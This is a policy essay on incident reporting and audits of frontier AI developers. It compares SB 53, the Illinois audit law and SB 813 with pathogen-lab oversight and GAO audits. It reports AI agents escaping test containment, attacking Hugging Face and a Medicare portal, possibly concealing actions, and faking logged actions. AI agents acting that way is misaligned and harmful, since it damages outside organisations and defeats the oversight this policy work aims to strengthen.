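The proposal deserves attention whatever the motive, because a reporting deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, and a company that does not monitor its tests will discover few. Select-agent laboratories must keep inventories, so their staff can find out when a vial is missing. To detect incidents, an AI developer needs detailed logs and someone to read them. But monitoring would not help the public much unless the law also required the company to report what it found.

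### The Midas Project's complaint

In September the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. The complaint was about published safety assessments, a separate duty from incident reporting. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In its framework, published in May, OpenAI promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control.

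According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026), OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of those tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project replied that this framework does not include an assessment of loss of control.

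The absence of the tiers is easy to verify, but whether it broke the law is for a court to decide.

The complaint was possible only because the framework and the safety reports were both public, which let an outside group check the reports against the framework's commitments and look for what was missing. Nobody outside government could do the same with incident reports, since SB 53 keeps them confidential. A company that failed to file one would face a challenge only if Cal OES, the attorney general or an insider noticed.

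### What the Carnegie report recommends

In November the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation, published a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as an answer to a dilemma. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, but people may get hurt while legislators wait for better evidence. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose information that can guide later laws, and gives public bodies some power to verify what the companies say.

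The report calls SB 53 a critical first step and warns that incidents like those of 2026 will probably become more frequent and more serious. It concludes that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about them and decide how officials should sort the reports. One of the report's contributors has since joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group now works at OpenAI.

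If SB 53 is meant to produce evidence, its definition of an incident defeats much of that purpose. Legislators passed the law to learn about risks before a disaster, but three of the four categories of incident trigger a report only after people have been harmed. California learned from OpenAI's website about the attack on Hugging Face, the kind of event that could have informed a better law.

### What should trigger a report?

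The most important part of a reporting law is its definition of a reportable event, because the other rules apply only to events that meet it. GovAI, a research group on AI policy, recommends that the laws cover near misses as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Its September brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, also calls for independent investigations of the most serious cases and for rules on which data a company must preserve.

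A reporting law for AI could adapt the laboratory definition of a release, treating an AI agent's escape from its permitted environment like a pathogen's escape from primary containment. Under such a law, OpenAI would have had to report when staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53's reporting provisions would not have let Cal OES order the company to stop testing, but officials could have asked what OpenAI was doing about the problem.

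The government lists select agents by name, and NIH sets common standards for containment, so a laboratory and its regulator mostly agree on what counts as an escape. AI companies, however, decide for themselves what each AI agent may do. Many AI agents have internet access for legitimate reasons, and the ones on DseWiki were allowed to read websites but not write on them. If a law relied on each company's own limits, the company with the loosest limits would have the fewest incidents to report. Legislators would need to define some reportable incidents in the law itself, such as access to another organisation's system without its consent.

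AI companies might also have far more incidents to report than laboratories do. About 230 registered entities reported between 158 and 219 releases a year from 2018 to 2020. A single AI developer may run thousands of agents at once, and many of them may try something forbidden that a safeguard blocks. Separate reports on every blocked attempt would overwhelm officials. A law could instead require prompt reports when an agent gets past a safeguard, and regular totals of blocked attempts. A sharp rise in those totals might show that a new model behaves worse than the last one.

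### How soon, and to whom?

A shorter deadline would have made little difference to the reporting of the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI announced its role the day after linking the agents to it. It could have mattered for DseWiki, which somebody on OpenAI's network visited on 21 June. If staff recognised the agents' messages that day and the law had covered them, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 24 June and a 15-day limit on 6 July, both before the Hugging Face attack began on 11 July.

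Companies often need time to work out what happened, which is a reason to allow a brief first report and a fuller one later. The select-agent rules do this by requiring an immediate notification followed by Form 3, and SB 53 lets a company amend its report. After one of OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the company took a month to tell the Australian government and did so by e-mailing a general public inbox, Fischer and Presta report. OpenAI later apologised and accepted that it should have shared its early findings before finishing its investigation.

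The Medicare case also exposes a gap in who receives a report. SB 53 directs companies to report to Cal OES, and the AI Act to the AI Office, but the people whose systems an agent has entered need to know most urgently, because they may have to replace passwords or check whether data is missing. Hugging Face detected the intruder itself, but a smaller organisation might not. A law could require the reporting company to tell the victim directly, as many data-breach laws already require when personal information is stolen.

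For general oversight, whoever receives a report should be able to understand it and act on it. Laboratories report to programmes that employ specialists and can suspend a laboratory's work. Cal OES mainly prepares for and responds to emergencies, and AI incidents are a new subject for it. The AI Office has stronger powers, including the power to impose fines since August 2026, and its questions to OpenAI are an example of what a regulator can do once it has a report.

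### Does publicity discourage reporting?

Companies can argue that they will report less if the public can read their reports, and California sued OpenAI even though it had been open about Hugging Face. Even a company that obeys the law has some freedom to decide whether an event qualifies, how hard to investigate it and how much to write down. To address this concern, GovAI recommends trials of "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection if they reported early and frankly.

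Aviation offers some support for this view, because confidentiality there helps to collect reports of near misses without hiding crashes. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes, with limited protection from penalties. NASA removes names before publishing the reports, and it has received a very large number of them. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and a separate public body investigates major accidents and publishes its findings.

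The laboratory evidence does not show that keeping reports confidential is enough to make institutions honest. Federal law already exempted select-agent notices from FOIA requests when Texas A&M failed to report its infections in 2006, so fear of a records request to the CDC cannot explain much of that failure. Reports rose after Hammond exposed the university. The private-sector committees that left the NIH register without releasing their minutes were free to leave, but companies covered by SB 53 can opt out only if they stop training frontier models.

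Voluntary reporting has a poor record in AI as well. A Stanford study cited by CalMatters found that only three of 13 AI companies regularly reported incidents. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. None of these companies had a duty to publish, so such a duty could not have deterred them from reporting.

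The risk of discouraging reports is therefore a reason to keep some of them confidential, but not all. Companies could report near misses to the regulator in confidence, with some protection if they file promptly. When a company's agent enters somebody else's system, the company could publish a short notice once it has fixed the flaw, with a deadline so that it cannot use the repair to delay publication indefinitely. The protection should not extend to the harm itself, or a company could escape responsibility for an attack by reporting it.

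Publishing totals without names would not be an adequate compromise for AI. It works fairly well for select agents because about 230 institutions contribute to the totals, which can therefore show a trend without identifying any laboratory. But only a handful of companies train frontier models. If Cal OES receives two or three reports in a year, it may have to remove nearly every detail to keep the companies anonymous, and if it receives none, its first annual report will contain little information.

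## Could audits like those of the GAO reach AI developers?

An auditor can look for incidents that a reporting duty misses because the company doesn't recognise them or decides not to report them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body, has examined the oversight of pathogen laboratories repeatedly since 2007, and agencies have followed most of its advice. The GAO can already examine how the federal government tests and buys AI models, but it has no general power to read a developer's safety records. Illinois will require private audits of the largest developers from 2028, though each developer will choose and pay its own auditor.

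### How a GAO audit works

According to GAO's guide for Congress, a 1921 law lets the agency investigate how the government uses public money, and a 1970 law lets it evaluate the results of federal programmes. GAO can choose a subject itself, but most audits are required by law or requested in a letter from Congress, and members of the public have no right to one. GAO gives priority to audits required by law, then to requests from congressional leaders and senior committee members, and then to those from individual members. The senior committee members include the minority party's leader on each committee, who usually cannot issue a subpoena.

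Under the current law, in GovInfo's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, agencies must give the comptroller general, who heads GAO, the agency records that the work requires. If an agency stalls, the comptroller general can make a formal written request, and the head of the agency has 20 days to respond, according to OpenJurist's *31 USC 716*. GAO can then report the refusal to Congress and eventually sue.

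GAO can generally read information that an agency would black out for a FOIA requester, including confidential business information. It must protect that information as the agency would, so its published report may leave it out. In some cases, the president or the White House budget director can block a GAO lawsuit for agency records by certifying that FOIA would let the agency withhold the record and that its release would seriously impair the government's work.

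GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a study of high-risk pathogen research, shows how the office works. Five members of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, including its chairman, requested the study, which took two years. GAO staff read the policies and review forms of four agencies in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), interviewed officials and eight outside experts, and compared the agencies' practices with federal standards for internal control. They gave the department a draft and printed its reply in the final report.

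GAO cannot order an agency to follow its recommendations. It lists each one on its website and marks it open until GAO has confirmed what the agency did.

### What GAO found about laboratories

GAO's September 2009 report covered laboratories at biosafety levels 3 and 4 in government, universities and companies. GAO found that their number was growing and that no federal agency was responsible for tracking the growth or judging the combined risk. It recommended putting a single body in charge of evaluating these laboratories across the government. It repeated the recommendation in 2023 and said the evaluation should include privately funded research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. By December 2025, the government had not acted on the recommendation.

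After several safety lapses at federal laboratories in 2014 and 2015, GAO examined eight departments and 15 of their agencies for its next major report, *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016). It checked their safety policies for six elements, including incident reporting, training and inspections. Five departments and nine agencies had policies that lacked at least one element, and three departments and five agencies had no policies. At four departments, senior officials did not routinely receive reports of laboratory incidents, typically because no rule required anyone to send them.

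GAO made 33 recommendations, and some took years to have an effect. The Department of Agriculture began requiring laboratories to report incidents to its senior officials within two business days only in September 2020. The Department of Defense agreed that its senior officials should routinely see inspection results from laboratories not registered for select agents, but left those results with the head of each laboratory. GAO closed that recommendation as not implemented.

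In a 2017 review, GAO found that the Federal Select Agent Program was not fully independent, because the departments that run it also own some of the laboratories it inspects. The programme had also not formally assessed which activities posed the highest risk, so its inspections may not have concentrated on them. GAO recommended that the programme assess both problems. By December 2025, agencies had carried out 49 of the 58 recommendations GAO had made on pathogen research over the previous decade.

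In its 2026 report, GAO examined how four HHS agencies judge the risks of pathogen research before they fund it or let their own scientists begin. It found that the agencies had procedures for identifying the dangers and checking the proposed precautions, but published little about the results. In December 2024, for example, HHS agencies sent a White House adviser a report on the risks of "dual use" research (work that someone could misuse to cause harm) and the precautions in place, but did not give the public the same information. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration said they did not publish such details because nobody required them to, while officials at the CDC supported releasing more.

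GAO recommended that HHS regularly publish the outcomes of its reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk and the number of high-risk projects. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and in June 2026 GAO still listed the recommendation as open. But the audit had already made some of the missing information public. NIH officials told GAO that NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the pathogens and toxins that the dual-use policies covered.

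For this audit, GAO studied the agencies' procedures but did not inspect laboratories, so its report cannot show that the research was safe. GAO's record also suggests that agencies respond best when one department can fix a problem by changing its own rules. The 2009 recommendation, which would require several departments to accept a new evaluator, has not been carried out in 16 years.

### The limits of Bowsher v. Merck

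GAO can subpoena a private organisation's records only if a law or an agreement already gives it access to them. For a company that sells to the government, that agreement is usually a contract clause. The main ruling on which records that clause covers is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bowsher v. Merck & Co., Inc.* (1983).

In 1973 the drug company Merck agreed to sell medicines to two federal agencies at fixed prices. The medicines were ordinary commercial products that Merck also sold to the public. Each of the four contracts let the comptroller general examine "directly pertinent" records. The next year, the comptroller general demanded Merck's cost records to check whether the prices were reasonable. Merck refused and went to court.

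The U.S. Supreme Court allowed GAO to see the direct costs of making and delivering the medicines, such as materials and labour. But it barred access to the costs of research and development, marketing, distribution and administration, unless Merck had attributed them to the contract. The government argued that its payments helped cover those costs too. The justices answered that this reasoning would leave few of a contractor's business records private. They noted that Congress had added the word "directly" in 1951 to limit "snooping" into companies, and said any change was up to Congress. In *The Comptroller General's Authority to Examine Contractor Books and Records*, Feldman argued that Congress should reform the law.

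AI companies often sell to the government much as Merck did. An agency that buys access to a commercial model is buying a product developed for many customers, and the company's tests of its next model are research and development. GAO could therefore probably see what the company spent to serve the agency, but not a report on AI agents that escaped from an internal test. GAO would have a stronger claim if the agency had paid for the test. An agency could also ask for a wider access clause, though a developer with many private customers might turn down the contract.

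The Supreme Court had decided three years earlier, in Forsham, that a federal grant did not give the public access to a private group's files. Bowsher placed a similar limit on the GAO's access.

### What GAO could examine now

GAO could use its existing powers to investigate the government's own AI safety work. It could ask CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, for its agreements with developers and the test results it stopped publishing. It could also assess whether the centre has the staff and independence it needs. GAO could demand the framework for reviewing new models, which the administration has kept secret, because it is an agency record, and could report on it to Congress in classified form if necessary.

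A separate audit could look at procurement, including what safety information agencies request before buying a model and whether anyone checks that information. Audits like these would show how well the government watches developers. They would reveal an accident only if the developer had told an agency about it.

In its work on AI, GAO has been able to get lists of uses from agencies, but has had to rely on what companies chose to publish. In July 2025 it reported that the agencies it had examined listed 282 uses of generative AI in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. For a study published in April 2025, it tried to establish how much energy and water generative AI consumes, but found that companies generally did not report the details.

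### METR's investigation at OpenAI

A developer can also invite outsiders to investigate. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave access to two employees of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of their access.

The three investigators saw far more than a records request would have produced. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the models' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The original plan allowed two days at OpenAI's offices, but they spent six because OpenAI invited them back twice to deal with gaps in the data. They revised their report substantially each time.

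OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week. The two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI had asked for the one about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The others were which models took part, what instructions they had received, what they did and why, and whether they had concealed their actions or worked together.

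The agreement excluded several questions an accident investigator would normally ask. The three could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into other systems, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also could not assess OpenAI's own investigation or planned repairs.

They also could not ask whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. They published on 26 August, nine days before the public learned of the agents' messages on DseWiki. An auditor free to follow the evidence might have heard about the messages, although six days was very little time to search so much material.

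OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. In return, the investigators could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They wrote that it had not, except where noted. One of these exceptions concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model behind the attack.

The investigators took no payment, but they depended on OpenAI in other ways. They could not search its systems themselves or question the main model. To get through the transcripts, they used about $400,000 of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues admitted they could not rule out that it had misled them.

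In October METR also published a review of how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents, and it reported gaps in the system.

METR has proposed deeper investigations after serious incidents to determine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the company's remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so a shorter one might have to give the public the basic facts first.

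A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of the METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, wanted investigators to have as much access as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. The reader suggested that the law should compel companies to grant this access after severe enough incidents if they did not agree to it. The board can issue subpoenas and publishes its own findings, so under a similar arrangement OpenAI could not have chosen the dates or edited the result.

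### Audits in state law

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which would have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The auditor would have checked whether the developer complied with the bill's safety rules, and would have had access to unredacted documents as necessary. A state agency would have written binding rules for the audits.

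Under a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, the developer would have published the auditor's report, with deletions only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or other confidential information. The state's attorney general could have seen the full text on request, but the bill exempted that copy from California's public-records law. Legislators explained that the full reports might contain proprietary information or details that could threaten public safety.

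SB 53, the successor to California's SB 1047, does not require audits. One draft would have required them from 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow, but the requirement was dropped. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had recommended a policy of "trust but verify". ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 leaves out much of the verification, so the state might enforce it only in fairly egregious cases. The Midas Project, for example, could see that OpenAI's risk tiers were missing but could not check what the company had done in private.

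Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed a law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that neither California nor New York has such a requirement. From 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an auditor every year. Those that don't face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

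The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and must normally describe what kind of information it removed and why.

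The audit covers the part of the act on safety frameworks and transparency reports. Each developer writes its own framework, so the auditor will largely check whether the company kept promises it chose to make. The audit does not directly test the duty to report critical safety incidents, which is in another part of the act. An auditor might still come across an unreported incident, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to such incidents.

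State officials in Illinois may see less than SB 1047 would have shown California's attorney general. The Illinois act gives them access to the audit report "with redactions", although it exempts any unredacted copy they hold from the state's public-records law. The exemption also covers any of the auditor's notes and working papers that reach the state.

California addressed the subject again in September 2026 with SB 813, which requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of AI systems. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to use one. A companion law creates a register of AI auditors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the framework was a first step towards a system with more required or expected audits. OpenAI called California's laws a step in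 the right direction but said it would prefer the federal government to require independent assessments.

| Audit | Who appoints the auditor? | Who sets the scope? | What must the organisation hand over? | Who publishes the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO audit of an agency | Congress gives GAO a permanent role | GAO, in response to a law or request | Agency records, by court order if necessary | GAO |
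| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer | State law and regulations | Unredacted materials needed to check compliance | The developer, with redactions |
| Illinois law (audits from 2028) | The developer | State law and the developer's own framework | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | The developer, with redactions |
| METR's investigation | OpenAI and the investigators, by agreement | OpenAI chose the dates, and both sides agreed the questions | Nothing beyond what OpenAI agreed to share | The investigators, after OpenAI's redactions |
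| California's SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an assessment | The developer and the assessor | Nothing under this law | The law does not require publication |

The Illinois audits come closest to GAO's in that a developer cannot lawfully refuse them. But if the developer withholds a file, the auditor cannot sue to get it. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and the attorney general may not know the file exists unless the auditor mentions it.

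### Security, expertise and false assurance

Developers have good reason to worry about giving outside auditors access to their systems. An auditor could leak trade secrets or become a target for hackers, and someone who stole a powerful model could do great harm. However, the METR investigators worked at OpenAI's offices, and Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on site. Auditors also don't need a copy of the model to examine how staff responded to an alert.

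Security rules can also weaken an audit. Illinois allows a developer to restrict note-taking and copying. Yet under the same act, auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards, by which they are expected to keep evidence for their conclusions. An auditor who leaves without notes would struggle to defend a critical finding. The developer could keep the evidence in a secure room where the auditor and state officials could return to it.

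Expertise may be harder to find. Few people outside the developers understand how training shapes a model's behaviour, and some of those who do may have worked for a developer or hope to work for one. Even the METR team needed OpenAI's model to help read the transcripts.

Much of GAO's work on laboratories did not require knowing biology. In 2016 it found that accident reports were not reaching senior officials. The warnings that OpenAI missed in 2026 suggest a similar problem. An experienced auditor could trace who received each warning and what they did about it, and hire specialists for the technical questions, as GAO does.

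The most serious objection to audits is that a favourable report can make people feel safer than they are. Officials may also keep quiet about accidents, as they did when GAO visited Texas A&M, so an auditor of an AI company would need to check what staff said against logs and messages. Even logs may be unreliable, because the METR investigators found that agents had faked some of the recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. The fakes they found were small tests, but they might have missed more convincing ones.

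An auditor who depends on a company for next year's fee also has a reason to be lenient. Illinois forbids tying an auditor's payment to the audit's result, but a developer can still replace an auditor whose report it dislikes. Financial auditing has long had the same problem. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Under SB 813, California will develop procedures for suspending or removing approved organisations and must consider conflicts of interest among the grounds.

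The legal value of a good report affects how hard companies look for a lenient auditor. An early version of SB 813 would have protected AI companies from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The final law makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in such a lawsuit, so an injured person can still try to prove that the auditor missed something.
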